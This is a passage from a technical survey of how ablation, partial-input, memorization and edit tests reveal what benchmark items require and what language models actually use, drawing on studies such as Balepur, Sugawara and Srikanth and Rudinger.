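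Balepur and colleagues also read the questions that LLaMA-2 had inferred for 100 ARC items, 50 of which it then answered correctly. For 43 of the 50 correct answers, at least one option answered the inferred question, and 18 of these 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions inferred for the 50 wrong answers had the same meaning as the original. No match was word for word, so LLaMA-2 is unlikely to have recalled the questions verbatim. The 42% applies only to items that the model got right, so it overstates how often LLaMA-2 could recover a question from ARC as a whole.

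A person with access to Google answered the inferred questions for another 100 items, so that LLaMA-2's own mistakes in answering would not count. The person scored 100% when the inferred question matched the original, but only 29.3% when it was answerable and did not match, compared with 25% for guessing. A wrong reconstruction therefore helped very little, and most of the correct answers that followed one probably came from luck or from cues in the options.

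Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, both with and without having them write out their reasoning first. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 model-dataset pairs when models saw the full input, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly from the options alone.

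They then read 180 of the written traces from three of the models. The traces contained recalled facts, elimination of false statements, patterns among the options, attempts to guess the question, and choices based on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. When a trace included a guessed question and the final answer was right, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

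We would expect this difference if recovering the question led to the right answer. But a model could also pick an option because of a cue and then make up a question to suit it, and that question would match the original more often when the option was right. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the traces reflected the models' decisions. In one, they altered the options, for example by duplicating the correct answer, and the models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. The traces passed all three checks, though the researchers still treat them as "soft evidence".

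In another case, the question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers removed the cue identified in Gemini's reasoning by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini no longer found the answer without the question.

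*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses question inference to detect shortcuts in individual items. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling. An item counts as having a shortcut if models answer it correctly from the options alone but infer a question that does not match the original. GPT-5's judgments of whether the questions matched agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items.

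The rule needs a correction for lucky guesses. It relies on a majority vote of three models. If all three guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right 16% of the time. Their inferred questions would rarely match, so the rule would count these guesses as shortcuts.

In the newest measurement, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 12 models only the answer options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus recovered 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the weakest model recovered 9.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each written question matched the original. In a check on pairs with known verdicts, it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatched pairs.

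Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared these results with the models' answers to the same questions in the normal format. Each model had both reconstructed and correctly answered between 6.9% and 25.2% of the questions. It had correctly answered another 55.9–71.0% that it had not reconstructed. They conclude that familiarity with the questions does not account for most of the scores. That may be right, but failure to reconstruct a question is weak evidence that a model has not seen it. Many people who can't recall a question from its four options would still recognise it and its answer if they saw it again.

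The models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Memory could explain this, but so could easy questions that have distinctive options. The study doesn't measure how many right answers depend on reconstruction, because the models never had to answer from the options alone.

### Memory of the test item

Researchers often test for memorization by deleting the end of an item and asking the model to continue. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) measures how often a model reproduces the rest of a mathematical problem and how often it answers the problem correctly from only part of the text. The second measure is an ordinary ablation test, except that correct answers after the deletion count as a sign of memorization. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases after seeing the first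 60% of each problem.

A model can continue a problem exactly without having memorized it, because the end of the problem may be easy to predict. Anand (2026) examined this on seven open models in *How Much Is Left Matters*. The test flagged a problem if the model's continuation overlapped closely with the true text. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words missing, but 5.5% of those with at least 25 words missing.

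Anand also used problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest held after all seven models were trained, so none of them could have memorised the problems. Given the first 80% of a problem's words, the models still reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, often because only a standard phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 40% or 60% of the words, they produced no exact matches.

Comparing several families of models helps separate memorization from predictability, since a predictable ending should be easy for all of them to complete. Anand counted a close match as specific to one model only if the typical overlap for models from other families was low. With 60% of each problem visible, this requirement reduced the flagged share of MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Qwen therefore showed signs of memorization that predictable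 wording did not explain.

The test can also fail to detect memorization. Two of the models were developed from Qwen2.5-Math models, which are known to reproduce many of these problems, yet they showed almost no specific recall. Later training may have stopped them from reproducing the text verbatim, even though having memorized it still helps them answer.

Another test adds a hint that would help only a model that has memorised the source. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, gave three models the first 35% of a question and its image, with or without the exam's name and year, and found no strong evidence of memorised questions. *BenchMarker* instead searches the web for each item, and found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Finding a question online shows that a model could have been trained on it, but not that the model memorised it.

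Rare copying does not rule out memory either, because a model can remember what a text said without remembering its words. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), models filled in missing spans of text, and fewer than 0.15% of about 1.28 million responses were nearly verbatim copies of the original. Verbatim memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the responses, but the models could still have remembered the content, so new items remain the better control.

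### Right answers without restoration

A model can also answer a damaged item correctly without restoring what is missing. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. When they replaced 40% of the numbers in the test sequences with wrong ones, the larger model still gave the correct next number in half of the cases.

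The model had therefore learned to cope with errors without any training on them, but this does not show that it reconstructed the original numbers. If someone changes the second number in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the model can still get 12 from the last two numbers without correcting the second. Garg and Beck say that matching outputs do not show whether the model preserved the original computation, so they also compared its internal activations on the damaged and clean sequences.

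The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. At the position where the model predicts the next number, the similarity stayed around 0.95 when the answer was right but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong. This is better evidence of restoration than the output, but it isn't proof. Activations at this position have to represent the answer, so two inputs that lead to the same answer may produce similar activations there even if the model never corrected the damaged number.

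The evidence from larger language models is less clear. With mild damage, such as scrambled letters, the cosine similarity between activations for damaged and clean prompts was often similarly high for right and wrong answers. A simple classifier could still tell the two sets of activations apart almost perfectly, which suggests that signs of the damage remained even when the model answered correctly.

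A researcher could test restoration more directly by training a classifier to predict the original number from the activations at the damaged position. The classifier should succeed on new sequences and outperform one given only the damaged input. Otherwise the classifier, rather than the model, may be reconstructing the number.

Garg and Beck's results also show how much a solver's training affects reconstruction. After further training on sequences in which half of the numbers were wrong, the model still reached 50% accuracy with 90% of the numbers wrong. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The damaged sequences already contained enough information, but the original model could not use it.

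### Checking that the information has gone

Sometimes a feature needs no reconstruction because the ablation never fully removed it. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on text after shuffling the words within each sentence. The models did almost as well on standard language tasks as a model trained on normal text, which suggested that word order matters little.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that the shuffled training text still contained information about order. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first, using the models' internal representations of those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model and 71.8% for a model trained on shuffled text. For a model with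 no way to represent position, the figure was 50.2%, no better than chance.

Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before the usual step of splitting rare words into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. The models could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together.

Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. If a sentence's $n$ words are shuffled randomly, each pair of neighbouring words has a $1/n$ chance of staying together in the same order. On average, one pair in five survives in a five-word sentence, but only one in 25 in a 25-word sentence. A tester can count the surviving pairs before running the model.

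Ravishankar and colleagues also found tasks on which the models trained on shuffled text did much worse. One task asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." If "Sid" and "Mark" are swapped, "he" now refers to Mark, but the sentence contains the same words, so no solver could recover the right order from the words alone.

Jiang's refit check tests for incomplete removal inside a network. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a quantity from the network's activations along some direction $w$. To remove the quantity, researchers often delete that direction:

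$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w,$$

where $h$ is the original set of activations and $w$ has length 1. The check is to train a new probe on $h'$. If the new probe reads the quantity as well as the old one did, the information is still there.

In the earlier example, the network stores the answer twice, so $h=(y,y)$. Suppose the probe reads only the first number. Then $w=(1,0)$ and $h\cdot w=y$, so

$$h'=(y,y)-y\,(1,0)=(0,y).$$

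The old probe now outputs 0 on every item, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second number. If the old probe had used both numbers equally, with $w=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, then $h\cdot w=\sqrt{2}\,y$ and $h'=(0,0)$, so the same procedure would have removed everything. Both probes are perfectly accurate on the original activations, so the researcher can't tell from their accuracy which one will lead to a complete removal.

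When one of Jiang's networks had to track how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy was 100% both before the deletion and after refitting. On the task of tracking odd and even counts, accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%. This is why Jiang then deleted more directions. In the example, deleting $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$ leaves $(0,0)$.

Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted equal numbers of random directions. In two pretrained models on the odd-or-even task, deleting 256 probe directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions removed less than 3%. The control mattered more on the bracket task, where deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removed between 31% and 64% of the above-chance accuracy, depending on the network.

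The refit check uses linear probes, so it can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The removal has failed if a new probe does better than chance, but the information may still be there even if it doesn't.

The same check works on test inputs. Suppose a tester deletes a patient's sex from a medical record and trains a classifier to predict it from what is left. If the classifier beats the best constant guess on new records, information about the patient's sex is still available, either because the deletion missed a trace of it or because it can be inferred from the rest of the record, such as a list of drugs.

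A classifier may be able to recover a patient's sex after it is deleted because the deletion left traces of it or because the rest of the record predicts it. To find out which, the tester can replace each patient's sex with the result of a coin flip, run the deletion again, and train the classifier to recover the coin flip. Nothing else in the record is related to the coin flip, so a classifier that is right more than 50% of the time on new records must be using something the deletion left behind. If the classifier can recover the patient's real sex but not the coin flip, it is reconstructing sex from the rest of the record.

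## Sorting items by whether the feature is reconstructable and whether it is necessary

A model that still answers an item correctly after an ablation may not have needed the missing feature, or it may have guessed the feature and used it. To tell these apart, Sugawara and colleagues ask two things about each item: whether a solver can reconstruct the feature, and whether the feature is necessary for the answer. This gives four cases, which they call alpha, beta, gamma and delta. Here is a small item for each:

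| Case | Reconstructable? | Necessary? | Item after the ablation | Removed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | No | No | "The [missing] bus left at 9:15." When did the bus leave? | red | 9:15 |
| Beta | No | Yes | "The shop sold [missing] apples on Monday and 12 on Tuesday." How many apples did it sell in total? | 8 | 20 |
| Gamma | Yes | No | "Mia flew from Paris, the capital of [missing], to Rome." Where did Mia land? | France | Rome |
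| Delta | Yes | Yes | 7, 9, [missing], 13: double the third number. | 11 | 22 |

In the alpha item, nobody can tell what colour the bus was, but the colour doesn't matter. If a model still gives the right time, the tester can conclude that the item doesn't require the colour. If the model gets the item wrong, the cause can't be a lack of necessary information. The gap may have disrupted the model's processing, its answers may vary from run to run, or it may have been relying on the colour unnecessarily.

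Without the missing number, the total in the beta item could be almost any number from 12 upwards. A model can answer 20 only by luck, from memory of the item, or from a cue that the tester overlooked, so a correct answer is a reason to check the item again. A wrong answer is expected. The range of possible totals shows that the item requires the missing number, which the model's failure alone wouldn't prove.

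In the gamma item, most readers can fill in "France", but Mia lands in Rome whether or not they do. If the model still answers correctly with the country removed, we can't tell whether it filled in the country, but we can conclude either way that the item doesn't require it. If the model now answers incorrectly, the possible causes are the same as in the alpha item.

If the model still answers a delta item correctly after the number is removed, the result is misleading. The model probably noticed that the numbers go up in twos, worked out that the missing one was 11, and doubled it. It still had to find the third number in a list and double it, so a tester who removed the number to find out whether the item tests that skill would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. A wrong answer is hard to interpret too, because the model may have failed to spot the pattern even though it can double a number.

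### Forty annotated items

To find out how common delta items are, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 items from SQuAD v1.1 and 20 from RACE, all of which BERT-large had answered correctly with the full input. They applied four of their ablations to these items. For each result, annotators decided whether they could guess the removed features in the part of the passage that justifies the answer. They also decided whether guessable features were necessary, meaning that "the correct answer becomes undecidable without them". The table gives the number of items out of 20:

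| Dataset and ablation | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, content words only | 9 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| SQuAD, words replaced with part-of-speech tags | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SQuAD, all words shuffled | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| SQuAD, words shuffled within sentences | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| RACE, content words only | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| RACE, words replaced with part-of-speech tags | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
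| RACE, all words shuffled | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| RACE, words shuffled within sentences | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Function words were the only features the annotators could often guess. They could guess them in 11 of the SQuAD items (55%) and 3 of the RACE items (15%), and they judged that none of these 14 items needed the words. They found no delta items. Sugawara and colleagues took this as support for their main result, that the questions BERT-large could already answer do not necessarily require complex language understanding.

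### Items that only people or only models can solve

The same 40 items also went through a companion sorting, by who could solve them after the ablation:

- Case A: both people and the model.
- Case B: people but not the model.
- Case C: the model but not people.
- Case D: neither.

An item counted as solvable for people if they could find a reasonable justification for the answer in the altered passage. Sugawara and colleagues regard case A items as easy and not requiring complex understanding. In case B the model may not be solving the item the way people do, and in case C it may be exploiting biases people can't see. Only case D items may require the skill the ablation targets.

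| Ablation | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT-large | RACE, people | RACE, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| All words shuffled | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |

The largest gap is on RACE with all the words of the passage shuffled, where people could solve 6 of 20 items (30%) and BERT-large solved 15 (75%). Even if BERT-large solved all 6 items that people could solve, it also solved at least 9 of the 14 that they couldn't. Guessing among four options would get 9 or more of those 14 right only about 0.2% of the time.

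One of these case C items asks what we can learn about Chris Ulmer, a teacher in Florida who starts each class by calling up his students individually to praise them. The correct option is "He praises his students one by one." The shuffled passage reads like "kids combined , t always of ( has ) mean problems", and people found no basis for an answer in it. BERT-large still chose the right option. The shuffled text contains "individually" and "each", which are close in meaning to "one by one", so the model may have matched those words to the option. It may also have found a cue in the options themselves. BERT-large got 41.0% of the RACE questions right without the passage and 34.9% without the passage or the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

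These successes cast doubt on the beta labels. The annotators had labelled the same 14 items beta, meaning that the word order was necessary, but BERT-large answered at least 9 of them without it, or about 7 after allowing for lucky guesses. In every row of the two tables, the share of items labelled necessary exactly equals the share that people couldn't solve. The labels therefore record what people need to solve an item, which may be more than a model needs.

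Whether such an item requires the feature depends on how strong the remaining evidence is. *GeoPID* (2026), a study of how models use visual information, makes this distinction in sorting questions about images. A question is "text-sufficient" if the text and general knowledge determine the correct option without the image. It is "text-prior" if a reader of the text alone would lean towards the correct option without being certain. If BERT-large answered correctly because the shuffled words determine the answer, the beta label is wrong. If it relied only on a hint that happens to work on RACE, the label can stand, but the item is still a poor test of whether a model understands word order.

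A much larger study found many case C items. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences and phrases from the evidence for or against a claim. Three models then classified the remaining evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient, and three annotators judged whether it was sufficient. When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed on 972 of 1,000 items. But when all three models kept their original, correct verdict, the annotators judged that necessary evidence was missing from 430 of 1,000. The models may have relied on patterns in the wording of the claims or on facts learned in training.

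### How much a count of zero shows

Finding no delta items among 20 doesn't mean that there are none in the dataset. If a share $p$ of all the items are delta items, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a sample at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 13.9%, so up to about one item in seven could be a delta item.

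Only items with guessable features can be delta items, so we can also ask how often a guessable feature is necessary. SQuAD had 11 items with guessable function words, which gives an upper bound of 23.8% on this rate. RACE had only three, which gives a bound of 63.2%, so its sample provides almost no information about the rate. The 160 judgments in the table of annotations can't be pooled to tighten the bound, because they cover the same 40 items and 120 of them concern a different ablation that left almost nothing to guess. Lowering the bound to 5% would require 59 items with guessable features and no delta items among them, and lowering it to 1% would require 299.

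The main conclusion about SQuAD, that most items do not test function words, would hold even in the worst case. BERT-large kept about 88% of its SQuAD score with content words only. If 14% of the items it first solved were delta items, and it still solved all of them after the ablation, then roughly 74% of the items it first solved would be other items that it still solved. That is still a majority, but it would not be safe to claim that hardly any item tests function words.

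The bound covers only sampling error and assumes that every label is right. Sugawara and colleagues warn that annotators find it hard to completely ignore a feature they have reconstructed. A reader of "Virgin Mary reputedly appeared Saint Bernadette" supplies the missing "to" almost without noticing, so the clause seems clear enough without it. Annotators who make this kind of mistake label delta items as gamma, which makes a count of zero more likely.

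Atanasova and colleagues did find items that resemble delta items. If annotators thought the remaining evidence was enough, they had to say whether the removed part was irrelevant or repeated elsewhere. They judged the removed part necessary in 2,225 of the 3,000 items, irrelevant in 692 and repeated in 83. Their agreement was high, with a score of 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people.

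A repeated fact is trivially reconstructable, and it presumably matters to the verdict, or the annotators would have called it irrelevant. Repetition was more common when the researchers removed whole sentences (67 of 1,200 items) than when they removed phrases (16 of 1,800). These shares don't apply to fact-checking data in general, because the researchers chose equal numbers of items on which the models agreed that the evidence was enough, agreed that it wasn't, and disagreed. One could object that a reader can use the other copy of the fact without reconstructing anything. In that case the verdict requires the fact, but not the removed sentence.

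### Two senses of "necessary"

The definition of a delta item also contains a logical difficulty. Write $r$ for the rest of the input and $v$ for the value of the removed feature. The full input determines the correct answer, so $y = h(r,v)$ for some function $h$. If the feature follows from the rest of the input, then $v = g(r)$ for some function $g$, and therefore

$$y = h\big(r,\,g(r)\big).$$

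The right-hand side contains only $r$, so if the rest of the input determines the feature, it also determines the answer. A feature is *necessary as information* if the answer is undecidable without it. A reconstructable feature can't be necessary in this sense, so delta items can't exist. The annotators' instructions used this sense, so taken literally they guaranteed a count of zero for any sample.

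If the feature is guessable but not certain, the same reasoning holds approximately. In the notation of the earlier sections,

$$I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})\;\le\;H(X_j\mid X_{-j}),$$

so a feature can't add more information about the answer than there is uncertainty about the feature itself. If a reader can guess a yes-or-no feature with 90% confidence, it adds at most 0.47 bits. An item can then be a weak kind of delta item, in which the guess is usually right but the answer isn't quite settled.

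Several formal definitions have the same consequence. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) translates problems into variables and equations, and counts a variable as known if the problem states its value or if the value follows from the rest. A problem is underspecified only if the variable it asks about is not known. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. The equation is $y = x_0 - 1$, and nothing gives the starting number $x_0$, so this is a beta item. If the problem added that Janet had started with a full box of a dozen, $x_0$ would count as known and nothing would be missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) likewise counts a premise as missing only if the question has no unique answer without it.

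Under the older definitions of relevance, which Kohavi and Sommerfield (1995) also use in *Feature Subset Selection Using the Wrapper Method*, a feature that follows from the others is likewise at most weakly relevant. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out that such a feature doesn't have to be a copy of any of them. The missing 11 is not a copy of 7, 9 or 13, but a reader can infer it from the three together.

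Delta items exist if "necessary" means *necessary as a step*, so that every way of reaching the answer uses the feature's value, even if the solver has to guess it. Some artificial problems come with a list of their steps. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes TreeCut, a dataset of generated arithmetic problems in which a single chain of calculations leads to each answer. Its makers can remove one link and be certain that the problem is unsolvable. If they left in a second clue from which a solver could work out the missing value, they would have a delta item. Ordinary questions have no such list, and the requirement that every way of reaching the answer use the value is hard to meet.

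Even the number sequence seems to fail it. A solver can add the second and fourth numbers, $9 + 13 = 22$, without working out that the third is 11. But this shortcut works only because the numbers are evenly spaced. If the list were 7, 9, 20, 13, the correct answer would be 40, and the shortcut would still give 22. So it makes sense to count only methods that would also be right if the feature had a different value. Such a method has to use the value when it is present and supply one when it is missing. A practical test for a necessary step is therefore to change the feature to another possible value and see whether the *correct answer* changes.

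The sense of necessity a tester needs depends on the claim. If the claim is that nobody can solve the item without the feature in the input, the tester needs necessity as information. Delta items then can't occur, and any survivor not due to luck or memory of the item counts against the claim. If the claim is that the item tests a skill, such as understanding word order, the tester needs necessity as a step and must watch for delta items. Sugawara and colleagues drew conclusions about skills but defined necessity in terms of information, so their count of zero doesn't rule out the problem that worried them.

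### A protocol for judging items

The protocol below combines ideas from several studies and is not an established method. It has judges write down what they have reconstructed instead of asking them to ignore it.

1. Show the ablated item to about five judges who have seen neither the original nor the correct answer. Each judge lists the fillings that could plausibly go in the gap and divides 100 points among them.
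2. Average the points for each filling. The more points the true filling has, the more reconstructable the feature is.
3. Put each filling with at least 5 points into the gap. Ask other judges, who don't know which filling is the original, for the correct answer to each version. If the answer varies, the feature is necessary as information.
4. Do the same with some possible values that got few points or none, provided that the item still makes sense. If the answer varies now, or the item no longer has one, the feature is necessary as a step.

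If the true filling has most of the points, the item is delta when the answer varies in step 4 and gamma when the answer never varies. If the points are spread out, the item is beta when the answer varies in step 3 and alpha when the answer never varies. Any cut-off for "most", such as 80 points, is arbitrary, so the tester should report the points as well as the case.

Judging before seeing the original is an accepted precaution. For *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark about editing Word documents, annotators made each edit from the document and the instruction alone before comparing their result with the reference answer. The benchmark kept 280 of its 312 candidate items after this check. The idea of listing alternatives comes from the annotation instructions in *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which deals with errors in descriptions of planning and logistics problems. Annotators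 had to list the different repairs that fitted the evidence, and could label an error recoverable only if exactly one repair fitted. They could not favour a repair merely because it was likely or the default.

The points have to fall on the *true* filling, because judges can agree on a wrong one. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) gave English speakers a verb and two nouns from a real sentence in random order, such as "chewed bone dog", and asked which noun was doing the action. Participants were right about 89% of the time. In the first of four English experiments, more than 90% of participants chose correctly for 71% of the items, but for at least one item every participant was wrong. The hardest sentences had an inanimate subject and an animate object, as in "shops have owners". Other sentences,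 such as "Petrarch meets Laura", are equally plausible with the nouns swapped.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that cues such as word order are necessary to show who did what in at most 10–15% of sentences. That estimate may be too low, because some of the right answers were probably guesses. If all the wrong answers were guesses too, correcting for guessing raises the share to about 22%. Asking judges to divide points between the nouns avoids this problem, because a judge who has no idea can give each noun 50.

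Here is the protocol applied to four items, with invented but plausible points:

| Item | Removed | Points | Answers to plausible fillings | Unlikely value and its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, [missing], 13: double the third number. | 11 | 11: 96; 10: 4 | 22 | 20 → 40 |
| "Anna bought the car [missing] Ben." Who owns the car now? | from | from: 60; for: 40 | Anna or Ben | Not needed |
| "The Virgin Mary reputedly appeared [missing] Saint Bernadette." To whom did she appear? | to | to: 97; before: 3 | Saint Bernadette | with → no answer |
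| "Rosa was born in [missing] and retired in 2020." Was she at least 18 in 1990? | 1957 | 1948–1965, none above 15 | Yes | 1980 → no |

The number sequence comes out as a delta item, as it should. The car item is a beta item, which shows that a function word can be necessary even in a very simple sentence. If that word were missing and a model answered "Anna", the model might only have picked the more likely preposition.

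The SQuAD item about Lourdes is harder to classify. No plausible filling changes the answer, so "to" isn't necessary as information, and the annotators' definition would make this a gamma item. But if the Virgin Mary had appeared *with* Saint Bernadette, the sentence would no longer show to whom she appeared, so the test in step 4 makes it a delta item. Some of the 11 SQuAD items with guessable function words might change category in the same way. BERT-large's success on this item doesn't show that it restored the "to", since it also found the answer by pattern-matching when every word was a tag. Identifying which method a model used requires a different kind of test, in which the full input changes and the model has to respond.

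The item about Rosa fits none of the four cases neatly. Nobody can guess the exact year, but it isn't necessary because every plausible year gives the same answer. An implausible year could change the answer, since someone born in 1980 could have retired at 40. The solver needs to know roughly how old Rosa was, and can infer this from her retirement. If the tester defines the feature as "roughly when Rosa was born" rather than the exact year, this becomes a delta item. It helps to define the feature only as precisely as the question requires. The same applies to long passages, for which judges can't list every possible filling but can list the facts needed to answer the question.

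If the rest of the input strictly implies the feature, the tester has to change both the feature and the clue that implies it in step 4. Suppose the number sequence came with the statement that each number is two more than the one before. Replacing 11 with 20 would contradict the statement, and the judges couldn't give a sensible answer. The tester could instead use the list 7, 10, 13, 16 and say that each number is three more than the one before.

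Judges will also use general knowledge, even when told not to. The annotators in the fact-checking study were given that instruction, and their errors in the qualifying test suggest it was one of the two they found hardest to follow. It is easier to let judges use what they know and mark each filling that depends on it. The tester can then report separately which features follow from the text alone.

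The protocol can't detect cues that people don't notice, as the RACE items with shuffled words showed, so a tester should also run a few models on the items that the judges label beta. If the models do clearly better than guessing, either the remaining input contains a cue that the judges missed or the models were trained on those items.

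## Testing whether the model uses the feature

When the third number is missing from the list 7, 9, [missing], 13, a model can reach 22 by inferring 11 and doubling it or by adding 9 and 13. A tester can find out which method the model uses by keeping the list complete and changing the third number to 20, since only doubling then gives 40. This is an *edit test*, which changes a feature to another valid value, so that the input stays complete and normal, and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

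Whether an item needs a feature doesn't determine whether a model uses it. Model C used one of two identical features, though either would have been enough. A model can also ignore a feature that the item needs. In one SNLI item, the premise is that a little girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. Nobody can label this pair without the premise, but a model that ignores the premise might still correctly answer "contradiction" because hypotheses about odd scenes often contradict their premises.

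After an edit, a model can give the new correct answer, keep the old one, or give some other answer. Accuracy lumps the last two outcomes together, so it helps to count them separately. Two medical benchmarks, *MedEinst* (2026) and *MamaBench* (2026), give a formal definition of keeping the old answer. If $x$ is a case with the correct diagnosis $y$, and $x'$ is an edited case with a different correct diagnosis $y'$, the model is stuck on the old diagnosis when

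$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y.$$

*MamaBench* contains 217 such pairs. The two cases in each pair differ in as few details as possible, such as one symptom or its timing. A model that gives the original diagnosis both times may not have used the changed detail. A model that gives a third diagnosis probably used the detail but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### A model that could have ignored the premise

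Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used an edit test to check whether models trained on full SNLI items rely on shortcuts in the hypotheses. (NLI is natural language inference, the task in SNLI and MNLI.) They trained one RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on the full items, which reached 91%. Many researchers had taken results like the 70% as a sign that models trained on the full items use these shortcuts too.

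The 21-point gap shows that the second model used information from the premises. But it might have used them only when the hypothesis gave no clue to the label. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore edited only items that the hypothesis-only model, or a simple model based on words and short phrases, had labelled correctly. These were the items most likely to contain a shortcut.

They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In the ox example, the new premise has the girl sitting on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise). One researcher edited each item by hand, and another labelled the result without seeing the old label or the intended new one. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa = 0.78).

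There are six ways to change one of three labels into another, and Srikanth and Rudinger made 50 edits of each kind. The table shows how often the full-input model gave the new correct label:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

They edited another 300 items from δ-SNLI, in which a model has to decide whether a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. Accuracy on the edited items was 76% in one direction and 75% in the other.

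Srikanth and Rudinger summarise these results as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy". That is true of the SNLI average, about 73%, but not of the edits from neutral to entailment, where the model got only 21 of 50 items right. If its true accuracy on such edits were 70%, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The published figures are also the best of five training runs.

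When the model failed on these items, it mostly kept the label "neutral". It followed 90% of the edits from contradiction to entailment, so it had no general difficulty recognising entailment. It also followed 78% of the edits from neutral to contradiction, so it did not always keep "neutral". One possible reason is that a neutral hypothesis usually adds a detail that the premise leaves open. To reach "entailment", the model has to find support in the new premise for every detail of the hypothesis, whereas a single conflict is enough for "contradiction".

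Srikanth and Rudinger ran the word-and-phrase model on the edited items to check that the edits had not introduced obvious new cues. It scored 16% on SNLI, well below the one in three expected from guessing. The selection of items partly explains the low score, because a model that repeats a correct old label is always wrong after the edit.

They conclude that partial-input tests are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring part of the input but not that it is. The edit test supports this for SNLI, because a model that ignored the premises could not have followed nearly three quarters of the edits. But the model failed to follow more than a quarter of them, and following an edit shows only that the model used the premise, not that it reasoned about it as a person would.

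### Swapping in parts of other items

Writing edits by hand limits how many datasets a researcher can test. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* automates the edit by replacing one part of an item with the same part of another item chosen at random. In natural language inference, an unrelated premise should make the correct label "neutral", so the test uses only items that the model first labelled "entailment" or "contradiction". The score, called attentiveness, is the share of these labels that change, averaged over five random swaps per item. Other tasks have their own default answers, such as "no answer" when the passage is unrelated to the question.

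The study covered ten datasets, and the results varied much more between datasets than the SNLI experiment might suggest:

| Dataset | Part replaced | Attentiveness, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | Premise | 97–100% |
| MNLI (a larger test of the same kind, with three labels) | Premise | 47–82% |
| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | One sentence | 79–100% |
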